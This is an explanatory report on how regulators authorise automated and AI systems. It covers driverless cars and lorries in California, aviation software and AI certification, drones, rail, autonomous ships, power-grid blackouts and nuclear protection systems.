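California gives permission in stages. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a driver aboard, another for driverless testing and a third for deployment, when the public can use the vehicles. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission. The DMV can attach conditions to its permits and suspend them, as it did with Cruise.

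Under the rules the DMV adopted in 2026, a company has to complete 50,000 test miles with a car, or 500,000 with a heavy lorry, before moving to the next stage. The mileage gives engineers time to find obvious faults but is weak evidence of safety. At the human rate given in the previous section, a driver would average about 0.2 injury crashes in 50,000 miles. A car three times as dangerous would average about 0.6, and would still have a 57 per cent chance of completing the 50,000 miles without an injury crash. The DMV's decision therefore has to depend on the other evidence the company supplies.

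California also had to decide what police should do when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. In September 2025 officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket, because there was no driver to name on it. Since July 2026 police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours. Through these notices, which are not fines, the DMV learns of illegal manoeuvres even if nobody was hurt, as with the closed freeway lanes, and can look for a pattern. Separate state rules cover remote staff.

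### Should a heavy lorry have a person aboard?

California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person in every automated lorry over 10,000 pounds, and Governor Newsom vetoed both. Newsom argued in 2023 that existing law gave the state enough authority. The DMV's 2026 rules have since made it possible to get permission for driverless lorries.

The Teamsters union and other supporters of a mandate point to the harm a lorry can do. A loaded American lorry can weigh 36 tonnes, giving it about 18 times the kinetic energy of a two-tonne car at the same speed. Supporters also want to protect drivers' jobs. Drivers have duties besides driving, too. Federal rules require the driver of a stopped lorry to set out warning devices within ten minutes, and somebody has to notice a shifting load or talk to the police.

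Developers of automated lorries reply that software does not get tired, whereas federal law limits human drivers to 11 hours at the wheel. They also argue that keeping a person aboard removes most of the saving from automation. Their strongest argument, drawn from research on supervision, is that someone who spends hours overseeing a machine that rarely fails is unlikely to react within a second or two when it does.

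A mandate is therefore hard to justify as protection against sudden crashes, except in early testing, when failures are frequent and specialists can work short shifts. It makes more sense for slow tasks, but a roadside crew or equipment on the lorry may be able to do those. In 2025, for example, Aurora obtained a temporary federal waiver to use flashing beacons on the cab instead of warning triangles. Protecting jobs is also a legitimate aim, but legislators should debate it openly, because a safety test cannot settle it.

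### National or state rules

American states license drivers and write traffic laws, while the federal government regulates vehicles. Software that drives is both a driver and part of the vehicle, so both levels of government can claim authority to regulate it.

Companies want one national rule because a lorry travelling from Texas to California should not need different software at each state border, and because 50 state agencies are unlikely to each find a team able to assess a safety case. Sidley describes regulation around the world as fragmented and inconsistent, and the same complaint applies within the United States.

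States answer that no federal rule exists to override theirs. The closed-lane incidents support their position, because Waymo's June recall under the federal system did not end the problem and the California DMV had to step in. Cities also have to deal with blocked fire engines long before a federal investigation ends.

The federal government could assess the driving system while states decide where and when to suspend it, but this would work only if the federal assessment existed first. A law that removed state powers while NHTSA was still collecting comments on voluntary guidance would leave a gap in oversight.

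### Safety cases or fixed tests

A fixed test gives every maker the same task and a clear result, and it lets outsiders compare two cars. Federal law requires American standards to be specific and objective, as Sidley points out, so the planned performance tests fit the American system more easily than a safety case would.

The argument against relying on fixed tests is that no list of tests covers every situation on public roads, and that a manufacturer can tune its car to pass the tests on the list. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the UN's drafters therefore relied less on such tests. A safety case can also cover a new kind of design without a new regulation.

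But in a safety case, the maker both sets the safety claims and supplies the evidence for them. Vague requirements add to the problem. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) quotes one that says a system should drive "safely and dynamically by appropriate choice of trajectory and speed", which no laboratory can measure. In comments on another draft, the ETSC argued that an audit alone cannot show that a car will obey another country's traffic rules, and asked for tests on that country's roads. Regulation 157's approval form instead lists the countries for which the maker has declared that the system was assessed to comply with local traffic rules.

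It is harder to show that a vehicle is safe when its software uses one AI model for everything from camera image to steering. Japan told the UN group in October that such systems are difficult to explain and to investigate after an accident. An auditor would find it hard to trace how such a model reaches its decisions, which is a reason to test its behaviour more. But a system trained on vast amounts of driving may pass a known test and fail in a slightly different situation.

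Regulation 157 combines the two methods through an audit, track tests and road tests, which seems better than using either alone. Fixed tests suit hazards that cars have already handled badly, such as school buses and closed lanes. An assessor can vary the details without notice so that the manufacturer cannot prepare for one layout. The draft guidance for Regulation 185 is less firm about how many people should take part in tests of the fallback. The European Commission proposed removing references to statistical methods from the explanation of this number, though it encourages such calculations elsewhere. Without a set number, tests with either six or 59 drivers could be considered "sufficient".

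### Are SAE levels fit for law?

Several laws depend on the levels of driving automation, although a level records only the maker's intention for the system. Regulation 171 refers to Level 2, China's standard refers to Levels 3 and 4, and NHTSA's crash-reporting order has separate categories for Level 2 and for automated driving systems.

Because a company's obligations depend on how it classifies its system, makers have a reason to choose a convenient label. Suppose two companies sell cars that steer through cities equally well. One calls its system Level 2 and tells the driver to watch, while the other calls its system Level 4 and has to apply for California's testing and deployment permits. The first company faces fewer obligations, even though its cars may be more dangerous because its customers will stop watching. Critics have made this complaint about Tesla, which classes Full Self-Driving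 as Level 2. For a prototype, the label can even depend on what the company plans to build.

The labels also confuse specialists. Inside Global Tech lists Regulation 157 among the rules for driver assistance, although under the regulation the system drives instead of the driver. A level also doesn't indicate how fast, in what weather or how well the system drives, and all three affect the risk more than the difference between Levels 3 and 4 does.

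The argument for levels of driving automation is that the law must specify in advance whether the driver has to watch the road, which depends on how the system is designed. Drivers need to know this before crash statistics are available. Shared terms also help authorities in different countries understand one another's approvals. These are good reasons to distinguish assistance from automated driving, but they do not justify accepting a manufacturer's word for which category its car belongs in.

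Britain's Act handles this better. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test only if the maker intended it to travel without a person monitoring it and the authority finds that it can do so safely and legally. A maker that claims its system only assists the driver stays outside the test, so the Act also lets ministers restrict the words used to market such cars. Some duties could also be based on observed use. If cameras show that drivers of a Level 2 car regularly stop watching the road, the regulator could require the maker to meet the stricter rules or change the system.

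### How far the rules require proof

The new UN rules require evidence from simulation, track tests and real driving, but not formal proof. The American vehicle standards, which rely on physical tests, and California's mileage requirements do not require it either. A manufacturer may still include a proof in its safety case, as the maker of the example robotaxi did for the following-distance rule.

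Regulation 157 comes closest to a specification that a prover could use. An engineer could use its cut-in formula to prove that a car which brakes at 6 m/s² within 0.35 seconds avoids a collision in every cut-in that meets the stated conditions. The proof would cover all speeds, whereas a track test covers a few. The assessor would still need measurements showing that the car detects the intruding vehicle and brakes that fast.

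A prover cannot check whether a vehicle's driving is "competent and careful" until the maker has defined that standard in numbers. Regulation 185 leaves the definition to the maker and its review to the approval authority, which needs staff who can tell whether the proved property is the right one. Switzerland asked the drafters whether the regulation's competence requirements for approval authorities also apply to those that only receive another country's approval. Britain's representative replied that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval.

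## Getting permission in aviation, rail and shipping

None of the road rules calls for a formal proof. Since 2011, aircraft makers have had a standard for submitting proofs in place of some tests, and European railway standards recommend proof for the most critical software. Aviation, rail and shipping also have rules that keep people in charge, and all three are arguing about how many people they need and where those people must be.

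### Aviation: evidence in proportion to the harm

Certifying an airliner starts with working out what would happen if each of its functions failed. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) lists the stages in ARP4761A, the current SAE guideline. Engineers assess the hazards of the aircraft and of each system, check the proposed design against those hazards, and later check the finished design. The severity of a failure's worst effect determines how often that failure may occur. It also determines the software's level under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, and that level sets how many objectives the developers must meet.

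| Worst effect of a failure | Highest average rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | What tests of the code must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect the outcome by itself |
| Hazardous: a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
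| Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | Every statement |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | No set coverage |
| None | No limit | E | 0 | No set coverage |

Regulators derived the strictest failure rate from the accident record. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided that tenth equally among them, which allows each one failure per billion flight hours.

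Nobody can confirm such a low failure rate by testing. By the 3/*r* rule used earlier for driverless cars, that would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 years for 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if one failure in 10,000 disables both channels, those shared failures alone reach the permitted rate. Regulators also forbid any design in which a single failure is catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

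This arithmetic does not work for software, which never wears out and fails every time the triggering conditions occur. DO-178C therefore sets no failure rate for software and requires evidence of careful work instead. For Level A software, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, a program might permit reverse thrust if the wheels are on the ground and either the throttle is idle or a maintenance override is on. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests can meet the requirement.

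The supplement DO-333 lets a proof replace some reviews and tests. The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning, the method must never report a property as true when it might be false, and engineers must justify every assumption. A proof about source code counts for the compiled program only if engineers also show that compiling preserves the proven property. Engineers must still run some tests on the aircraft's own computer.

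How rigorously a system is checked depends on how severe its failure is first judged to be. Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as only "major", because it expected the pilots to respond.

### Why neural networks do not fit

Test coverage reveals almost nothing about a neural network. In the two-neuron steering network described earlier, a single test at 0.25 metres from the lane centre runs every line of the program and triggers both outcomes of the ReLU. That test would satisfy Level A's coverage requirement without showing how the car steers at any other distance. Developers must also connect every function to a written requirement, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains, but no single weight in a network corresponds to a requirement.

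SAE International and EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation electronics, are writing a standard to fill this gap, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes its two halves: developers design and validate the trained model in the first, and in the second they put it on the aircraft's hardware and verify it there, relying as far as possible on DO-178C and its hardware counterpart. The committee has discussed using formal methods in the standard.

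The draft went out for comment in August 2025. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed it as a draft in late October 2026, with publication due by 31 December. Example uses and an analysis of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, are due in mid-2027. The same page describes AI software as "fundamentally non-deterministic". This is misleading for a network whose weights no longer change, because it returns the same output for the same input, and the difficulty is predicting its output for untested inputs.

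As of October 2025, no aviation authority had certified a safety-critical product based on machine learning, according to AOPA, an American pilots' association. The company Daedalean hoped its camera system for spotting other aircraft would be the first, and the American and European regulators were assessing it together.

### EASA's levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by its relationship to the person using it. EASA (2026) gives four levels:

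- *Level 0:* the AI gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision.
- *Level 1:* it helps a person to analyse information or decide.
- *Level 2:* it takes decisions or actions automatically while a person oversees it.
- *Level 3:* it operates with little or no human intervention at the time.

EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. They set general standards for systems that assist people (Level 1) or cooperate with them (Level 2). Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the comment period closed in March and that the agency had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will adapt the standards to particular parts of aviation.

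Level 3 appears only in a concept paper that EASA (2026) released in June. The paper considers operations where the responsible person is far away or absent, but it is guidance and does not authorize anyone to fly such a system. America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has been similarly cautious with its own AI. The airspace management system it introduced in September 2026 leaves controllers responsible for keeping aircraft apart, as *GURU* notes.

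A Level 1 assistant could cause a crash by recommending the wrong runway, so a system's level does not measure its danger. EASA therefore wants the amount of evidence to depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the system. It also recognises that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether that person could realistically do their job when things go wrong.

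In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European pilots' association calls "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach a decision. That would exclude most large neural networks. But bound propagation can establish limits on what a network will do without explaining its decisions, so a regulator could reasonably accept an opaque network for a narrow function with proved limits and a monitor. The regulator has less reason to accept one for open-ended decisions, where nobody can write down the limits.

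### One pilot in the cruise

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights by any jet or any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone for part of the cruise while the other sleeps. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), a study for EASA, concluded that nobody can currently show that this would be as safe as having both pilots in the cockpit.

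One reason is that somebody has to notice when a pilot falls ill. In one simulation, a colleague took 90 seconds on average to notice. The available sensors are less accurate than a colleague, especially when the pilot is confused rather than unconscious. A cabin crew member could check every 15 minutes, but the average delay would then be seven and a half minutes if illness is equally likely at any moment.

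The sleeping pilot also can't take over at once, because grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. The study's trial procedure kept the woken pilot out of decisions for 15 minutes, and most participants found this hard to obey. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeper has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness in which to wake, understand what is happening and put on a mask.

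A lone pilot also has no one to check their decisions. In one simulator session, the pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned. Toilet breaks are another problem, because healthy pilots go a little over two hours between them and the planned solo periods last two to two and a half hours.

The study does not show that the idea is unsafe. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to support the lone pilot, and one of the two simulator experiments had few participants. It found no effect of grogginess on how crews performed, though in its engine-fire test the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit. Pilots are already allowed to nap at the controls for up to 45 minutes while a colleague flies. But the manufacturers want to change a rule with a good record, so it is fair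 to expect them to provide the evidence. According to AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025), the agency says more research and new technology are needed before it can recommend flying large airliners with a single pilot.

Some small aircraft already carry a system that can replace an incapacitated pilot. Garmin's Autoland, which a passenger can start with a button, chooses an airport, flies there and lands. The FAA approved it for another turboprop on 30 September 2026 (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX Turboprop*). On an aircraft with one pilot, Autoland only has to do better than having nobody at the controls, whereas a system that replaced an airliner's second pilot would have to do as well as that pilot, including at noticing mistakes.

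### Drones beyond the operator's sight

American rules normally require a drone's pilot to keep it in sight. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would allow routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, at or below 400 feet. The rule was still not final on 3 December 2026, four days before the legal deadline, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. A senior transport official said in July that the final version would be very close to what was already public (FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*).

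Under the proposal, the drone does most of the flying, following its route and avoiding aircraft that broadcast their position. A flight coordinator monitors the flights and can intervene with simple commands, but has no stick and throttle. The company bears most of the responsibility, and an operations supervisor answers for the safety of the whole operation. Neither the coordinator nor the supervisor needs a pilot's licence. The manufacturer declares that the drone meets accepted industry standards, much as carmakers certify their own cars in the United States.

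The most disputed part of the proposed Part 108 rule is its right-of-way provisions. A crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to yield to a drone, except near airports, in the busiest airspace and over the most crowded areas. AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* reports that more than half of the original comments addressed these provisions.

Pilots often could not see a drone in time to perform this duty. FAA guidance allows 12.5 seconds for a pilot to see another aircraft, recognise the danger and turn away. If a helicopter at 50 m/s meets a drone at 25 m/s head-on, the pilot must see the drone from about 940 metres. At that distance, a drone two metres across looks as wide as a 1.5-millimetre dot at arm's length. It would be better for the helicopter to carry a portable transmitter so that the drone could give way instead. If the FAA keeps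 the duty, it should at least make sure first that such transmitters are cheap and reliable.

### Rail: why metros lost their drivers first

Railways use four grades of automation, all of which include a system that brakes a train if it is about to pass a stop signal.

| Grade | Who drives between stations | Who starts the train and handles the doors | Who must be aboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
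| 2 | Machine | Driver | Driver, watching the track |
| 3 | Machine | Attendant or machine | Attendant, who need not watch the track |
| 4 | Machine | Machine | Nobody |

London's Victoria line has used Grade 2 automation since 1968. Kobe in Japan and Lille in France opened Grade 4 lines in 1981 and 1983, decades before the first driverless taxis.

Fences, tunnels and, on many lines, platform doors keep people off the track, so those trains did not need to recognise pedestrians. They did not need to predict other drivers either. A train cannot swerve, and central signalling sets how far it may go, so it can stop for a train around a bend that no camera could see. If it loses contact with the signalling, it brakes, and the system keeps the next train away.

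Metro engineers can also use pessimistic assumptions without losing much capacity. Many systems assume the train ahead could stop instantly. For a train at 20 m/s that accelerates at up to 1 m/s² during a one-second reaction time and then brakes at 1 m/s², the following-distance formula gives 241 metres. With 100-metre trains, that allows one train about every 17 seconds. The same assumption nearly halved the motorway's capacity in the earlier example, but station stops usually keep metro trains at least 90 seconds apart anyway.

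Ordinary railways have level crossings, animals and trespassers, so few have reached Grade 4. The mining company Rio Tinto has run driverless ore trains in Western Australia since 2018, on a private network in an almost empty region.

The European standard EN 50128 grades signalling software by safety integrity level, up to Level 4. At that level, a companion standard tolerates between one dangerous failure per 100 million hours and one per billion hours, close to aviation's strictest figure. EN 50128 "recommends" formal methods at Levels 1 and 2 and "highly recommends" them at Levels 3 and 4. Its 2023 successor, EN 50716, still lists formal methods without making them compulsory. Aircraft developers who use a proof have to explain why it can replace a test, whereas railway developers who leave out a highly recommended technique have to justify the alternative. This probably helps to explain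 why railway developers adopted proof early for software such as that of Paris line 14.

### How many people should be on a freight train?

American freight trains usually carry an engineer, who drives, and a conductor. Railway companies want the option of running trains with one crew member, and unions want the law to require two.

The companies point out that many European freight trains have a single driver. They add that positive train control, which covers the main American lines where the law requires it, now automatically brakes trains that would pass a stop signal or go too fast. The unions reply that a second person catches mistakes and can act when something breaks. If a two-mile train stops with a fault at the far end, somebody has to walk to it, which takes an hour at 2 mph. A lone engineer would have to leave the locomotive unattended or wait for help.

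Accidents do not settle whether trains need a second crew member. In 2013, a train with a one-person crew rolled away after its engineer had parked it for the night, killing 47 people in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Canadian investigators could not conclude that a second person would have prevented the accident. The train that derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023 had three people aboard, but the trackside alarm about an overheated bearing came too late for them to prevent the derailment.

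The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) acknowledged in 2016 that it had no conclusive statistics on whether one-person crews are more or less safe than larger ones. This is unsurprising, because a modest difference in safety takes as long to detect for trains as for driverless cars, and few American trains have run with one-person crews.

The FRA proposed a two-person rule that year, withdrew it in 2019 and lost a court case over the withdrawal in 2021. The rule it issued in April 2024 requires at least two crew members on most trains. It exempts some operations, including certain existing one-person services on small railways, and lets other companies apply to run one-person trains by submitting a risk assessment. This is defensible while the statistics are so weak, provided the agency judges applications on their evidence. As with automated lorries, the case for a second person rests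 mainly on slow problems, such as a broken train or a blocked crossing, so a railway that stationed repair crews along the line could make a good application.

### Ships: a master who may be ashore

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, distinguishes four degrees of autonomy:

1. The ship automates some processes and supports decisions, with seafarers aboard who are ready to take control.
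2. People control the ship from elsewhere, but seafarers are aboard and can take over.
3. People control it from elsewhere, and no seafarers are aboard.
4. The ship's own system decides and acts.

A ship can change degree during a voyage, for example by sailing itself across open water and then being controlled from shore as it nears a port. The second and third degrees differ only in whether there is a crew on board, so the scale describes where people are as much as what the ship can do.

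The IMO is introducing its Code for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships in two stages. Under the timetable its safety committee agreed in 2025, a voluntary code for cargo ships was due for adoption in May 2026, followed by a period for gathering experience. A mandatory code is to follow by July 2030 and take effect in January 2032. Until then, the country whose flag the ship flies decides what to allow, within the existing treaties.

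IMO delegates agreed in 2023 that every autonomous ship must have a human master, whatever its degree of autonomy. The master need not be aboard if the technology makes that unnecessary, but must be able to intervene. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at a time.

Remote masters often have more time to react than remote drivers. If two ships approach head-on at 15 knots each and detect each other 12 nautical miles apart, they have 24 minutes before they meet. If they first notice the danger at two nautical miles, in a crowded strait, they have four minutes. A master responsible for several ships might manage the first case but not two encounters of the second kind at once.

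Other duties are harder to move ashore. Treaties require a ship's master to help people in distress at sea. Someone in an office can report a sinking boat or steer the ship towards it, but cannot pull anyone from the water. Collision rules require a proper lookout "by sight and hearing" and refer to the ordinary practice of seamen, which is as hard to quantify as "competent and careful".

### Machine limits, people or evidence

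| Rule | Limit on the machine | Required person | Required evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner software and crew | None on automation as such | Two pilots | Grows with the severity of failure |
| EASA's AI proposal | Assistance and supervised action | Someone to oversee it | Tests, data and a workable human role |
| US drone proposal | Low altitude and limits on weight | Supervisor and flight coordinator | Manufacturer's declaration |
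| Unattended metro | Moves only where the signalling allows | Nobody aboard | Safety case, with techniques graded by risk |
| US freight trains | Stops and speeds enforced automatically | Usually two crew members | Risk assessment for an exception |
| IMO's autonomous ships | Declared operating conditions | One master, possibly ashore | That the ship meets the code's goals |

When granting permission, aviation regulators rely most on evidence, while shipping regulators rely most on having a responsible person. Rail rules vary. A metro may run with no staff aboard, while an American freight train usually needs a crew of two.

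A required person is the easiest of the three for an inspector to check, because counting crew takes a minute and judging a safety case takes months. But a headcount does not show that the second person can prevent anything. Limits on the machine work best where the surroundings can enforce them, as a fenced track does, and are weaker at sea or in shared airspace. Only evidence can justify removing a person, and the cruise study suggests how to ask for it. An applicant should list everything the second person does, including tasks missing from the manuals, and show what will do each of them instead.

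## Setting limits on autonomy in nuclear plants and power grids

Power grids and reactors depend on automatic protection that acts without anyone's approval. Control-room operators deal with problems that develop over minutes or hours. As with drivers and pilots, the time available largely determines which decisions people can make.

### How long a grid can wait

European generators spin in step to produce alternating current at 50 cycles a second, or 50 Hz. When a large power station fails, the remaining generators at first make up the missing energy from their own rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls.

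The grid's inertia constant, *H*, is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply their full output. If a share *p* of generation disappears, the frequency *f* begins to fall at

*fp*/(2*H*) Hz per second

The 2 appears because the stored energy depends on the square of the speed, so a 1 per cent drop in speed releases about 2 per cent of the energy. With an inertia constant of 4 seconds, losing 10 per cent of generation makes the frequency fall at about 0.6 Hz per second. If nothing responds, the frequency drops by 1 Hz in 1.6 seconds and reaches 47.5 Hz after four seconds. Below 47.5 Hz, European generators may disconnect to protect themselves, which worsens the shortage.

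An operator who took ten seconds to approve a response would be far too late. Relays therefore cut off blocks of customers automatically as grid frequency falls, starting at 49 Hz in continental Europe. This is called load shedding. People still decide who loses power, but long in advance, when they choose the blocks and the trigger frequencies.

| Problem | Time to act | Response |
|---|---|---|
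| Short circuit on a line | About 0.1 s | A relay disconnects the line |
| Sudden loss of 10% of generation | 1 to 4 s | Generators and batteries adjust automatically, then relays shed load |
| Runaway voltage | Seconds to a minute or two | Automatic voltage controls, where the grid has them |
| Grid could not survive losing one more line | Often about 30 min | Operators change power stations' output, re-route power or cut off customers |
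| Restoring supply after a blackout | Hours | Operators restart the grid section by section |

### Ohio, 2003: enough time, too little information

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut power to tens of millions of people in the United States and Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report, *August 14th Blackout*, traces it to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy lost three major lines between 15:05 and 15:41.

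FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed at about 14:14, and nothing alerted the operators. The rest of the system kept collecting accurate data, but without alarms someone would have had to search screen after screen to notice a lost line. A neighbouring utility rang at 14:32 and again at 15:19 about a line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's staff saw no alarm and concluded there was no problem, a case of the automation bias described earlier. It was 15:42 before one of them told the computer staff that the system seemed "seriously sick".

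The regional coordinator should have provided a second check, but its warning tools were effectively out of service until 16:04. An analyst had switched off the automatic trigger for a program that estimates the state of the grid, fixed a fault, and then gone to lunch, forgetting to switch the trigger back on.

Investigators calculated that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load, before 16:05:57 could have averted the blackout. The operators had an hour to do this after the first major line failed, and 24 minutes after the remark about the computers. But FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme for cutting demand, few remotely controlled switches to do it quickly, and no simulator training for emergencies.

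At 16:05:57 a relay disconnected another major line, although the line had no short circuit. This type of relay divides voltage by current, and a low result normally indicates a fault, but this time low voltage and a heavy overload produced the same reading. Similar relays then helped spread the failure, and within about seven minutes more than 508 generating units had shut down. The Task Force concluded that people cannot stop such a cascade once it starts.

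### Spain and Portugal, 2025: too little time

On 28 April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed because the voltage rose too high. Long power lines tend to raise the voltage when they carry little power. Operators can lower it by connecting large coils called shunt reactors, which are unrelated to nuclear reactors. Generators can also lower it and can adjust continuously.

In the half hour before the collapse, power flows swung back and forth in two episodes. Operators calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, and disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage had dipped. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, confirms that the measures against the swings followed a protocol agreed with France and worked. These measures also left the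 lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise quickly |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

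Each power station that disconnected had been helping to hold the voltage down, so its loss pushed the voltage higher and disconnected others. About 42 per cent of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity was still unconnected at 12:32, but staff had to switch it by hand and ran out of time. Load shedding worked as designed, but it is meant for power shortages. According to Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, it raised the voltage further by removing demand, though blocking it would not have saved the grid.

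It is less clear what the operators knew beforehand. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) draws on control-room recordings in which operators discuss a shortage of voltage-controlling power stations in the south. They mention the market's ranking of power stations by price as an obstacle to starting more. The recordings do not establish whether the operators thought they had the authority to ignore this ranking. Iberdrola and Endesa, two power companies with an interest in how people judge the grid operator, paid for the review. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), maintained that enough power stations were running to provide voltage control. The European panel's simulations at least partly support the criticism of Red Eléctrica, because larger reserves of voltage control could have prevented the collapse. But the panel also found that several conventional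 power stations had delivered less voltage control than the rules required, and pv magazine reports that operators had no live display of the shortfall.

The Spanish operators could therefore have prepared better that morning, but they could not have saved the grid in its last minute. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* lists automatic switching of shunt reactors among the panel's recommendations. France already has it on about half of its equipment. EPRI describes a seven-second fault in Sweden in 2022, during which 35 devices switched automatically in quick succession and helped prevent a collapse. Such schemes need careful design because too many devices reacting at once could swing the voltage the other way.

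Automatic protection also needs checking. Some Spanish generators disconnected at voltages the rules required them to withstand, because their owners had set the protection threshold too low. The panel wants grid companies to investigate every unexpected disconnection during normal operation, which would expose wrong settings before an emergency.

### Reactors: half an hour without help

A reactor protection system shuts the reactor down when a measurement such as pressure or power crosses a fixed limit. Many plants measure each quantity through four channels and shut down when any two readings cross the limit, so one faulty channel can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one. In common designs, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, and a loss of power releases them.

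Shutdown stops the chain reaction, but the fuel still produces heat. A reactor with a thermal output of 3,000 MW produces nearly 200 MW just after shutdown and around 50 MW half an hour later. Over that half hour, the heat could boil away roughly 40 tonnes of water, so the plant has to supply cooling water as well as insert the control rods.

Designers of nuclear plants may not assume that operators will respond to an accident at once. In Germany and several other countries, they must show that automatic systems alone can keep the plant safe for the first 30 minutes of a design-basis accident. Other rules set a different period or calculate it from the time people need to diagnose the fault and act. Some newer designs can run much longer without operator action after an accident. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 to cool itself for 72 hours.

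This rule limits what a designer may claim, but operators can still act and cause harm. At Three Mile Island in 1979, emergency cooling pumps started automatically, and operators cut the flow because a misleading indication made them think there was too much water. A safety analysis should therefore cover wrong actions by operators as well as failures to act.

### How Darlington had to prove its shutdown software

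The Darlington nuclear station in Ontario has two independent shutdown systems, one that drops rods into the core and one that injects a liquid that absorbs neutrons. Its owner, Ontario Hydro, used software to determine when each system should act. In the late 1980s Canada's regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, was not convinced by reviews and tests that the programs were correct. It took advice from David Parnas, a software engineer who had developed ways of writing requirements as mathematical tables. The board then made a check using such tables a condition of the licence.

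Suppose the software must signal a shutdown when the pressure passes 10 units, and must not flicker on and off near the limit:

| Pressure | Signal |
|---|---|
| Above 10 | Shut down |
| From 9.8 to 10 | Same as before |
| Below 9.8 | Do not shut down |

The rows cover every possible pressure and never overlap, which a reviewer can check mathematically. If the first row read "above 10" and the second "below 10", the requirement would leave out a pressure of exactly 10.

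One team wrote tables of the required behaviour, and another derived tables from the program itself. A third team proved that the two sets matched, and a fourth audited the work. The effort was expensive and delayed the station. The regulator allowed the first reactor to start in 1990 but wanted the software rewritten because it would be hard to change safely.

Malhotra and colleagues call Darlington one of the earliest cases of a national regulator accepting proof rather than relying on testing alone. They credit a theorem prover with confirming the design, but people did the original proofs by hand, and the theorem prover was introduced with the later rewrite. Engineers also tested the software extensively. As with any specification, nuclear engineers still had to establish that the limits in the tables were right.

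### What American nuclear rules allow AI to do

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sketched five levels for AI in nuclear plants in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for 2023 to 2027.

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI not used | Nothing | Run the plant with conventional systems |
| 1: Insight | Helps with tasks that would not affect safety, security or control | Decide |
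| 2: Collaboration | Recommends actions that could affect them | Vet the recommendations and carry them out |
| 3: Operation | Decides and acts | Supervise |
| 4: Fully autonomous | Operates the plant and adapts to changes | Nothing that the system relies on |

An ordinary protection system is at Level 0, even though it acts without human approval, because engineers wrote its rules in advance. The NRC uses "autonomous" only for systems in which training on data determines both when to act and what to do. This distinction makes sense for a regulator because a reviewer can check a fixed pressure limit much more easily than a trained network.

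Assigning a level to a system does not authorize its use, and the plan says only that higher levels may need greater scrutiny. In early 2025 the agency was still considering whether AI needed its own regulatory guide, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). Existing guides often assume a staffed control room. Nuclear Engineering International notes that some explain how to keep the room's air breathable, which would matter less if nobody worked there.

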